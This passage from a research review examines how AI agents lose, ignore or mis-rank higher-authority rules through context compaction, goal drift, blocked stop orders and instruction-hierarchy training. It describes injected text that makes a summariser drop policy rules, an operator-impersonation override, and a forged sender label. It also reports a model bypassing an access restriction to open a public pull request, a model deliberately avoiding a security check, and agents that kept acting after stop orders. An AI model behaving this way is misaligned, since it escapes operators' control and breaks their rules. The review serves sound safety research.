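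In a group of five models, agents never broke a rule that was kept in the summary (90 sessions), but they broke 38% of the rules that were left out (315 sessions). An experiment with GLM-5.1 supports the view that leaving a rule out causes violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, so its clean record in the table is due in large part to how it summarises. But the agent also matters. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule 93% of the time and Claude 33%. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent is therefore too strong.

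The rule's position in the input mattered most. Across three models and five tasks, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in tool output. Compaction made no difference when the rule was in the system message. A rule's authority protects it only indirectly here, because the scaffold keeps the system message based on its role label and doesn't compare the authority of anything in the history.

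Compaction increased violations of a company's own rules much more than violations of general safety norms. Violations rose by 50 points for rules such as a spending limit, and by 6 for norms such as not wiping a production database. Training makes a model cautious about wiping databases, but the model can learn of a spending limit only from its context. An operator who tests a long-running agent only with obviously dangerous requests would miss most of this increase.

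Chen's summaries were very short, so the headline figure is higher than it would be in many products. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. But long jobs go through compaction repeatedly, and four rounds raised violations from zero to 78%. Chen also reproduced the failure with the summariser from LangMem, an existing memory library for agents. DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 sessions and GLM in 70%.

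An attacker can cause this loss deliberately by planting text in a document that tells the summariser to leave out policy notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the first version of this text, but after Chen searched for more effective wording, the model broke the rule 65% of the time. The summariser follows text that has no authority, which is an override, so the agent then works without the rule, which is displacement.

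Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores each rule outside the history and inserts it again after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and brought violations to zero in all seven models. However, the model still has to rank the pinned rule correctly against later messages. A message that impersonated the operator and withdrew the rule succeeded 17% of the time, or 10% when the pinned text warned that nothing in the conversation could override it.

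### What summaries keep

Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into conversations and agent histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that summarisers and other compaction methods kept only 17% of them on average. Constraints survived better in shorter histories and when they came near the end, close to the summary request. Emphasis helped somewhat, as calling a rule "an important constraint" raised its survival from 24% to 38% with one summariser.

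Many of these histories were separate conversations on similar topics joined together, so a rule stated in the first may have looked irrelevant to the later ones. Salle and colleagues examined real coding sessions instead, with 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and found that 81% survived. The kinds of constraint fared very differently:

| Kind of constraint | Dropped from the next summary |
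|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

The engineer's rule about the payments folder belongs to the last kind. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without such a rule. An agent can also recover much of what it has to build by rereading its files, but those files don't record a ban on touching a folder.

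In one set of long runs, agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The task prompt gave three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summarisation prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a rule that one summary omits rarely returns.

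The mix of models may explain some of that rise. The OpenAI models compacted more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so they contributed more of the later summaries. They also dropped more rules per summary, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73 and GPT-5.4 dropping 1.76, compared with 0.51 for Opus.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

A missing rule does no harm unless the agent meets a situation where the rule would have changed its behaviour. In the same program-building runs, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents broke 7 of the 24 that summaries had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that they had kept (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance.

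Compaction also cannot explain the first violation in 10 of the 12 runs in which Opus broke a rule, because those violations came before any compaction.

Santos-Grueiro found similar results when replaying real agent histories with less and less space available. Rules stored in a protected part of the input always survived, while those stored in the ordinary history could disappear or weaken. But in a separate behavioural test, the agents proposed no unsafe action in 90 runs, and Santos-Grueiro concludes that a missing rule alone does not show that an agent behaves unsafely.

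These findings are compatible with Chen's 38%. Chen's sessions all end with a request for the forbidden action, so the figure estimates how often a lost rule leads to a violation when someone makes such a request. Most stretches of ordinary work contain no such request. An operator needs both figures because a rule may matter only once in weeks of work.

A full context reset can remove the task along with its rules. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an October 2026 entry from OpenAI's reports on its own agents. After a reset, an agent "pursued an unrelated malicious email task" and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing email, though it never ran them. Zava recommends that the scaffold reload the task and its permissions before the agent uses another tool.

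### Rules that fade while still in the context

A rule can lose its effect without being deleted, as the English-only rule did when Kariyappa and Suh inserted unrelated exchanges. Gamage (2026) found in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that prohibitions lose their effect more easily than requirements. Agents debugging a simulated web service read a policy file with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. The user later asked for a long incident report, which tested all eight rules at once.

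Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time when the request came at turn 5, but 33% of the time when it came at turn 16. At turn 16, it still included the required incident number in every report. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any run length.

Gamage attributes the decline to accumulated text drawing the model's attention away from the policy. That alone does not explain why models keep following requirements after they stop following prohibitions. One possibility is that each reply containing the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a reply without bullet points contains nothing to remind it of the ban. Gamage expects security prohibitions to fade in the same way but tested only formatting rules. Security prohibitions may last longer, because models get far more training in keeping passwords secret than in avoiding bullet points.

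Accumulated text can also pull an agent away from its overall goal, a failure researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, found some drift in every agent they tested. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the earlier study's stock-trading simulation with newer models. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions. The newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

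The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued its drift, although the system prompt still stated the goal. They seem to have treated GPT-4o-mini's behaviour as a pattern to continue. The amount of text cannot explain their drift, because both had kept to the goal through a run of the same length when the earlier decisions were their own. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments.

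A direct test of the instruction hierarchy did not reliably predict which models would drift. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt over a contradictory user message more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but was more prone to drift in several settings. An operator therefore cannot rely on a short conflict test to predict how an agent will behave after inheriting a long history.

### The Slack rule and the public pull request

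OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case much like the contributor-guide example. An internal model built to work alone for long periods was attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark that ranks entries by how few steps they need to train a small language model. The model had instructions to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's own instructions are to submit them on GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code.

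The model found a significant improvement and got round an access restriction to open a public pull request. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

The instruction to use Slack outranked the benchmark's instruction, but OpenAI does not explain why the model didn't follow it. The Slack instruction may have dropped out of the model's context or stopped affecting its decisions. The model may have retained both instructions but ranked them wrongly. Or it may have correctly identified that the Slack instruction applied and pursued an official submission anyway. Reynolds warns that a single record of failure can reflect an instruction conflict, a scaffold failure, goal drift or omitted information, and the published account of this case does not show which of these occurred.

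OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, which gives some support to forgetting as an explanation. But forgetting the Slack rule would not explain why the model bypassed the access restriction, which it encountered at the time. In another incident, the same model wrote in its reasoning that it was deliberately avoiding a security check. Mowshowitz, commenting on OpenAI's report, doubts that forgetting was the real problem and argues that "goals are trumping instructions". In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz sees a similar willingness to ignore users' restrictions in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

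The model may also have ranked the instructions wrongly. Earlier models gave up on the pull request when they could not get past the restriction, which suggests that they had also chosen GitHub over Slack. If so, the new model's persistence explains why its post went through but not why it chose GitHub.

OpenAI could narrow this down by checking whether the Slack rule was still in the model's input. If it was, OpenAI could rerun the conflict without the hours of intervening text. If the model still chose GitHub, its reasoning might show whether it had misjudged the ranking or disregarded it.

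OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and reports that it then "remained aligned" through longer runs. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement and does not say whether the training helped with rules lost in compaction, rules that had faded, or both. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, so better memory may not be the only reason there were no serious incidents in the first weeks after the model's return.

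## How subtasks block higher-authority instructions in the agent's software

An instruction can fail even when the model would obey it. In the coding example, the operator's order to stop clearly outranks the login rewrite, but the model hasn't received the order because a subagent's work is occupying the agent's turn. Four resources can cause waits like this, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

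| Resource | Who holds it | Who waits | What ends the wait | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lock on a shared file | One of several parallel agents | The other agents | The holder releases the lock | One company's account |
| The agent's turn | A running tool call or subagent | A user's stop or correction | The call finishes, or the user interrupts it | Product documentation |
| Time before the job ends | Long subtasks | A safety check | The subtasks finish, if any time is left | Inferred from design |
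| Slots for model calls | Other agents on the same account or server | Any agent's next step | A slot comes free | One real incident, simulations and benchmarks |

### Locks and shared files

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, published Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an account of running hundreds of agents at once on a single project. In the first version of the system, all the agents had equal status and shared one file. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock kept two agents from claiming the same task.

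Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Some failed while holding a lock, some tried to take a lock they already held, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting, though Lin does not explain how Cursor measured this.

An agent's critical section can be very long because the model may be generating text during it. Threads on a phone typically release a lock within microseconds, but an agent that takes a lock and then works out what to do next holds it until the model finishes writing. If the agent never releases the lock, neither priority inheritance nor a priority ceiling can limit the wait.

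Cursor's agents all had the same rank, so no higher-priority task was waiting for a lower-priority one. If one of them had been working on an urgent fix the operator had requested, it would presumably have waited like the rest, which would have been a priority inversion.

Cursor then dropped the locks. Agents could read the shared state freely, but a write failed if the state had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The company settled on planners, which create tasks, and workers, which each finish one task without coordinating with other workers. Hundreds of workers could then push changes to the same branch with few conflicts. Cursor also tried an integrator agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but it created more bottlenecks than it removed. The outcome supports Yodaiken's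 advice to design systems so that tasks seldom compete for locks.

Many coding agents do not lock shared files, so parallel tasks can overwrite each other's work instead of delaying it. Li and colleagues, who compared agents with operating systems one mechanism at a time, tested this in October 2026 on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which shows what the scaffold allows regardless of the model's choices.

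In these scripted runs, a file changed after the agent had read it, and the agent then wrote its own version. Writing through the shell erased the newer edit in all three products. The built-in writing tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also erased it, but Claude Code's tool rejected the write. When the real model controlled the agent, the newer edit survived in all 99 valid runs because the model either reread the file or only added to it.

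The model's caution made up for the missing check in those runs, but most of the tools don't guarantee that caution. Suppose an operator corrects a configuration file while a subagent is working from an older copy. If the subagent writes its copy back, the operator's correction disappears until someone notices and makes it again.

### Orders that wait for a tool call

A turn is the series of model calls and tool calls that follows one message. The model takes in new text only when the scaffold makes the next model call, so a correction that arrives while a tool is running has to wait.

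Coding agents generally deliver such a message in one of two ways. Steering adds it to the current turn at the next opportunity, and queueing holds it until the turn ends. Steering is the default in Replit (*Steer or queue follow-up messages*). Queueing is the default in GitHub's Copilot SDK, a kit for building applications on its coding agent. OpenClaw and the coding agent Kiro offer both, and Claude Code treats messages and commands differently.

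| Product | Steering: when the model gets the message | Queueing: when the agent starts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | When the running tool calls finish | Commands wait until the turn ends |
| GitHub's Copilot SDK | Before the next model call, after any tool call already under way | After the turn, in order of arrival |
| OpenClaw | After the running tools finish, before the model's next decision | After the current run ends |
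| Kiro | At the next safe point, without interrupting an action in progress | After the turn ends |
| Replit | During the current turn | After the turn ends |

Even with steering, a message usually waits for the tool call in progress to finish. This resembles a ban on preemption during critical sections. The delay is negligible if the tool is reading a file, but an order to stop can be delayed an hour if the call has started a subagent that needs that much longer to finish.

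An order sent in the Copilot SDK's default mode may wait longer because each queued message starts its own full turn. An order to stop that arrives behind three follow-up requests waits for the current turn and then three more. The sender can avoid this by choosing steering, which in effect marks the message as urgent. GitHub advises developers to reserve steering for corrections.

Users can often cut the wait short. In Claude Code, pressing Esc interrupts the turn and sends the queued messages immediately. Ctrl+Enter also sends them, but it moves shell commands and subagents to the background where possible, so they keep running while the model reads the messages. OpenClaw has a "Send now" button that stops the running tools if they are interruptible. Otherwise, the message still waits.

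A subtask can also keep running after a timeout ends the wait for it. For example, when a shell command in Claude Code reaches its time limit, the scaffold normally moves it to the background. According to Anthropic, background commands have no time limit in a local session that someone is working in, though they do in unattended sessions.

Delivering an order to stop is therefore only half the job, because something then has to end the work. Li and colleagues tested this step with five runs in each product:

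- Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running.
- Codex CLI stopped the right task by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session.
- Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them.

The Claude Code failure arose because the task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the command, not to the command's own process. According to Anthropic's current documentation, which covers later versions, stopping a background task from the /tasks menu on macOS and Linux also stops processes that have detached from the task's shell. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because the menu is for the user and the experiment tested the tool that the model calls.

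It is hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether an order was delayed or disobeyed. When Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after Yue told it to stop, the messages could have been waiting for a tool call to finish (blocking), or the model could have read them and carried on (an override). A log of when each message entered the model's input would show which had happened.

### Safety checks that come late or never

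The idea that long tasks delay safety checks comes from the design of current agents, and Li and colleagues did not test it. The closest measurement concerns checks that agents did not make at all. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same programming jobs, repeating the comparison with five Claude models. Each team had one project manager and eight coders running on the same model.

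In one job, the agents built a program for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

Nobody could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients. That alone costs $108,000, which is over the $100,000 cost limit for the whole group. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

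Teams accepted more missed cases than single agents did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 points lower with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models did not always have larger gaps between teams and single agents. When the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12–17 points.

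To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every agent's transcript from the sepsis runs. The model recorded whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Their coders tended to keep to their own modules, and when they noticed a problem elsewhere, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent.

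These behaviours statistically account for most of the difference in the sepsis job. Single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for the model. Also adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference by 84%, to 0.039. The pattern was much weaker in the news job, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the difference only for Opus 4.7.

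Nothing blocked most of these missing checks. The coders shared a workspace and could run shell commands, so any of them could have tested the complete program once all the modules were ready. The only wait built into the job was for the slowest coder to finish.

If the job also has a time limit, a slow coder can use up the time for that test, which would be a true case of a subtask blocking a check. The published comparison could easily miss this because it records whether an agent tested the program but not how long the test was delayed. It also leaves out runs that timed out, where late checks would probably be found.

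The fixes that worked also suggest that no agent was responsible for the checks. Neither a group chat nor reviews by other agents reliably fixed the problem, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. Appointing a lead turns a standing rule to build a safe system into a task that someone has to finish.

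### Shared limits on model calls

Providers limit how many requests and tokens an account can use per minute, and parallel agents often share an account. In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues ran 11 Claude Code agents at once on a single account key (*HIVEMIND*, 2026). Three failed after connection failures, having used about 45,000 tokens each. The team believes all 11 would have finished if the agents had started their requests five seconds apart.

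HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider. It limits how many requests run at once, lowers that limit after errors, retries failed requests and gives each agent a token budget. It also sorts tasks into four priority levels, from critical to low.

The team tested HiveMind mostly with simulated agents and a simulated provider. With five agents, none failed with or without HiveMind. With ten or more, 72–100% of agents failed without HiveMind and 0–18% failed with it. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the simulated agents stopped at their first unrecoverable error. In the scenario modelled on the April incident, 73% of the agents failed without HiveMind, compared with 27% in the incident itself.

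When HiveMind only limited the number of requests, 82% of agents in that scenario still failed. Retrying failed requests helped most. Much of the harm therefore came from agents that could not recover from an error, and the order in which their requests ran mattered less.

Agyemang and colleagues list low-value work blocking high-value work among the problems that priorities should solve, but they raise it in a comparison with operating systems and did not measure it. This blocking can still happen in their design because a request keeps its slot until the model's response is complete. The default limit for Anthropic's models is five slots, so five long responses for low-priority tasks would keep a critical request waiting until one of them ended.

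Requests can also queue inside the server that runs the model. *Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured this for "programs", each a series of model calls serving one job. Many servers handle calls in order of arrival, so a short call may wait behind a long one, a problem known as head-of-line blocking.

Interrupting long calls does not always reduce waiting. In one example, a server that handles two calls at a time runs two long programs and two short ones. If calls run in order of arrival, the programs wait for a total of 18 units of time. The total is still 18 if the server interrupts long calls but gives every new call a high priority, because the long programs keep submitting new calls that go ahead of a short program.

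Autellix instead bases a call's priority on how much time its program has already used. For a program that makes one call at a time, the value for call *j* is

*p*(*j*) = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ⱼ₋₁,

where *t*ₖ is the running time of the program's *k*th call. Calls with lower values go first. In the example, this cuts the total wait to 12 units.

Luo and colleagues report that Autellix handles 4–15 times as many programs as vLLM, a widely used server, at the same latency. Part of that advantage comes from reusing earlier computation, which their basic vLLM setup did not do. Autellix handled about twice as many programs as a version of vLLM that also reused computation in the chat and tool-use tests under heavy load.

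A rule that favours new programs could starve old ones, so Autellix moves a call to the top queue when its program's total waiting time, divided by its total running time, reaches a set threshold. This protects long programs on average but could still delay an urgent order. Suppose an agent has used 20 minutes of model time when an operator tells it to stop. The call containing the order belongs to the same program, so on a busy server it joins a low-priority queue. With a threshold of 1, the server would promote the call only when the program had waited about 20 minutes in total.

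This example follows from the algorithm, but nobody has reported it happening. It would be a badly chosen priority rather than a priority inversion, because no lower-ranked task would be holding anything the call needed. The server would have no way to detect that the call was urgent.

### What passes between an agent and its subagents

When an agent delegates work, it passes instructions and permissions to a subagent, which sends back a report. An instruction's rank can get lost in each of these three transfers.

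In the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, the project manager read the whole job, divided it into eight modules and wrote instructions for each coder. The coders had separate contexts and, in the basic version, could not message one another. Each coder's information about the wider job came only from the manager's instructions or the shared files.

The experiments with the sepsis program tested the effect of passing more information down. The table shows the increase in safety score over the basic team, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

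| Change to the team | Increase in safety score | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety specification for all coders | 0.152 | 6% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 0.264 | 76% |
| Both | 0.318 | 62% |

The written specification made the program safer, but the coders did not test the whole program more often. They seem to have made more cautious choices within their own modules. Passing a rule down can therefore change how subagents do their own work and still leave nobody checking the combined result.

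Subagents inherit permissions more completely than instructions. Li and colleagues tested whether a subagent could write files outside the project's folder. In all 45 runs, across three products and three permission modes, it could do so exactly when its parent could. Each combination of product and mode had only five runs, so occasional exceptions are possible.

Priority inheritance only makes a task run sooner, but this inheritance gives a subagent its parent's access, however minor the subagent's task is. In the coding example, a subagent assigned only to document the login code may be able to post on the public issue tracker, even though its parent never passed on the rule against publishing flaws.

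When the subagent finishes, the scaffold gives its report to the parent with a label identifying the sender. The parent needs that label to tell the report apart from messages that have authority. Li and colleagues had subagents include a false sender label in their reports. Claude Code rewrote the false label and Gemini CLI enclosed the whole report in a structured format, so neither product treated it as a real label. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged, so the false label looked the same as a real one. The experiment did not test whether this affected the parent's behaviour. If it did, the result would be an override caused by a mistaken source, without any instruction having to wait.

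### The missing three-task case

None of these accounts and experiments shows a full indirect inversion in an agent, in which a higher-ranking instruction waits for a subtask and unrelated work keeps that subtask from finishing. Cursor's agents waited for locks, but the agents were equal in rank. The agents in the HiveMind incident competed for model calls, but no instruction was waiting for any of them to finish.

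The parts exist separately and could easily combine. Suppose the operator's order to stop must wait for a subagent that needs ten more model calls of six seconds each. If no other agents are using the account, the order waits one minute. If other agents on the account make each call wait 54 seconds for a slot, the order waits ten minutes. The subagent is L, the order is H, and the other agents are M, because they don't need the coding agent's turn but cause nine of the ten minutes of delay.

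An ordinary log of the coding agent would show only a slow subagent. To recognise the inversion, an engineer would need to know when the order arrived, when the model received it, how long each of the subagent's calls waited for a slot, and which agents held the slots during those waits. The last two are usually recorded outside the agent, if at all.

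## Training, prompting and checking models so that they keep the order

Overrides happen inside the model, unlike blocking, which happens in the software around it. To prevent overrides, developers can train the model differently, change its prompt, or step in while it produces an answer. These methods all work only if the higher-authority instruction is in the model's input, so they do not help when compaction has displaced it.

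### The 2024 training method

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) described how OpenAI first trained a model to follow such a ranking. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued that prompt injection worked largely because models gave a developer's system prompt the same weight as text from strangers. Their hierarchy put system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output, and they generated two kinds of training examples.

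In an aligned example, the lower-level instruction is compatible with the higher one, and the model should follow both. To make these examples, the team had a language model write requests with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and split each request into pieces. They placed the pieces at different levels, for instance asking for a poem in the system message and for Spanish in the user message. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

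In a misaligned example, the lower-level instruction conflicts with the higher-level one or is unrelated to it. The team trained the model to answer such examples as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. For instance, if the system message asks for the main verbs in a text and the user's text says that the model is now a greeting bot, the correct answer lists the main verbs in the user's text. The model learned to refuse when it could not sensibly proceed.

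Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy that had only ordinary capability training. Robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests, all of which showed gains, and by up to 34% on types of attack they had left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than a web browser. A system prompt that stated the ranking worked much less well than training.

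The trained model followed compatible instructions almost as often as the comparison model on most tests. It did worse on two tests designed to provoke over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). One consisted of innocent questions about the system message, and the other of requests that only looked like attempts to get round the model's safety training.

The team treated tool output more crudely, assuming that every instruction in a web page or tool result was misaligned and training the model to ignore it. A coding agent that learned this perfectly would keep the security flaw private but also ignore the contributor guide's commit format, which OpenAI now wants such an agent to follow.

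### Tasks that a program can grade

OpenAI's later training set, IH-Challenge, is for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways in which this can go wrong:

- The model may rank the instructions correctly but fail because they are too complicated to carry out.
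- If another language model grades the answers, it may reward the wrong ones.
- The model may learn a shortcut that earns rewards but is useless in practice, such as refusing everything.

Each IH-Challenge task is a short conversation. A higher-authority message gives a simple instruction, such as "Answer only 'Yes' or 'No'", and a lower-authority message is designed to make the model break it. The model writes the next reply, and a Python script checks whether that reply follows the higher-authority instruction.

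The script only has to check something visible, such as whether the answer is one of two words, because the task's designer has already decided which instruction should take priority. The tasks also vary so that no simple trick earns a high reward on all of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, the 2024 version used language models as judges and had no separate level for developers.

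In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks and generated new attacks during training. The model's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The table shows some of the separate results OpenAI published. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before training | After training |
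|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding over-refusal on IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training did not help with conflicts between system and developer instructions. OpenAI presents the last three rows under the heading of no capability regressions. The science results fit that heading, but the two chat scores dropped. They may have dropped because the script rewards an answer for obeying the higher-priority instruction, even if the answer is otherwise unhelpful.

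The trained model also reached the top of OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents. That test uses a fixed set of attacks, so the result does not show how well the model would resist someone who kept adjusting an attack until it worked.

### Reasoning about the conflict first

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to work out how the system and user instructions relate before answering. Their training set, VerIH, has 7,192 examples drawn from an existing collection in which each system message sets a constraint that a program can check. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user requests to conflict with the system message.

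In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. In the rewritten request, the user also asks the model to avoid special formatting. The program counts highlighted sections in either case, so the original check still works.

During training, the system prompt includes a hint to think step by step about how the two messages relate and to favour the system message if they conflict. The table shows the percentage of IHEval's conflict tests that each model passed.

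| Model | Reasoning, no hint | Reasoning with the hint | Hint and VerIH training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

VerIH training helped the four smaller models substantially. In the largest and newest model, the hint alone produced nearly all of the improvement. Companies now deploy models much stronger than any of these, so a good prompt may give those models most of the same benefit, though one model is weak evidence for that.

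Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B without letting it reason. This version passed only 45.3% of the conflict tests and accepted 77.6% of the harmless requests in a safety benchmark, compared with 97.6% for the version that reasoned. They tested each version the way they had trained it, so the gap may come partly from reasoning during the test. Still, VerIH training changed the reasoning traces as intended, with 92% of those on conflict tests explicitly discussing how the instructions related to each other, up from 68%.

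Training a model to copy the reasoning of a larger one gave similar conflict scores, between 62% and 66%. But when the team updated all of the model's parameters this way, its score on a general knowledge test fell from about 81% to 68%. Reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged.

VerIH covers only text conflicts between two levels. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to instructions in images, which it describes as a gap in earlier work.

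### Giving worse violations more weight

A stranger's web page that overrides a safety policy does more harm than a small clash between neighbouring levels. Bolliger and Jäger (2026) built this difference into training in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They number five levels from 0 to 4: the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, a user's saved settings, the user's message, and tool output or other data. This gives ten pairs of levels that can conflict.

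Their method is a form of preference training, which shows a model two answers to the same prompt and teaches it to favour one. In each example, a prompt *x* contains a conflict between level *i* and a lower-ranking level *j*. The preferred answer *y*₊ follows level *i*, and the rejected answer *y*₋ follows level *j*. Let *π* be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *π*₀ the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives to it. The margin is

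Δ*r* = log [*π*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − log [*π*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₋ | *x*)].

It grows as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Training minimises the average, over all examples, of the loss

−log *σ*(*β*Δ*r* − *δ*(*i*, *j*)),

where *σ* is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant, here 0.1. If *δ* is zero, this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method. A positive *δ* keeps the loss high until the margin is larger. Bolliger and Jäger set

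*δ*(*i*, *j*) = *α*(*j* − *i*)(*k* − 1 − *i*),

with *k* = 5 levels and *α* = 0.3. The first bracket is the distance between the two levels, and the second is the number of levels below the one whose instruction the model would be violating. If tool output conflicts with a platform policy, *δ* is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. If it conflicts with a user's message, *δ* is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3. The loss therefore aims for a margin 16 times as large in the first case.

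They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on all ten pairs:

| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| *δ* based on distance only | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| *δ* based on distance and level | 83.8% | 5.7% |

The last version beat standard DPO on both measures but refused more harmless requests than the distance-only version, although Bolliger and Jäger describe it as an improvement on both of the others. They trained each version once, so the 2.4-point gain over standard DPO in resolving conflicts could be due to chance.

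The full version resolved 97.5% of conflicts between platform policy and tool output, but only 71.9% of those between neighbouring levels. Standard DPO had the same weakness, so the smaller *δ* for neighbours is not the main cause. The clash between the operator's rule and the contributor guide spans three levels, and the full version resolved 94.0% of conflicts at that distance.

The software also added a learned marker to each token's internal representation to show the token's level. When Bolliger and Jäger removed these markers from the distance-only version, it refused 57.6% of harmless requests. Marking every token might also reduce role confusion, in which a text's style influences the model more than the label around it, but they did not test text that imitates another role.

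Some of the improvement over the original Llama comes from learning the new format. Before training, Llama resolved 24.5% of the conflicts in that format and 66.0% of the same conflicts in plain text. The full version resolved 79.3% in plain text. The models only gave written answers in these tests, so the results do not show how they would behave as agents. None of the tests used attacks tailored to the training.

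### Correcting each token as the model writes

Before choosing the next token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, which determines the token's probability. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts these scores when a lower-ranking message seems to have too much influence. The method requires no training.

IHDec first measures the influence of each role *R*, such as the system or the user, by removing that role's text and comparing the model's predictions:

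*I*(*R*) = JSD(*P*(· | full input) ‖ *P*(· | input without *R*)).

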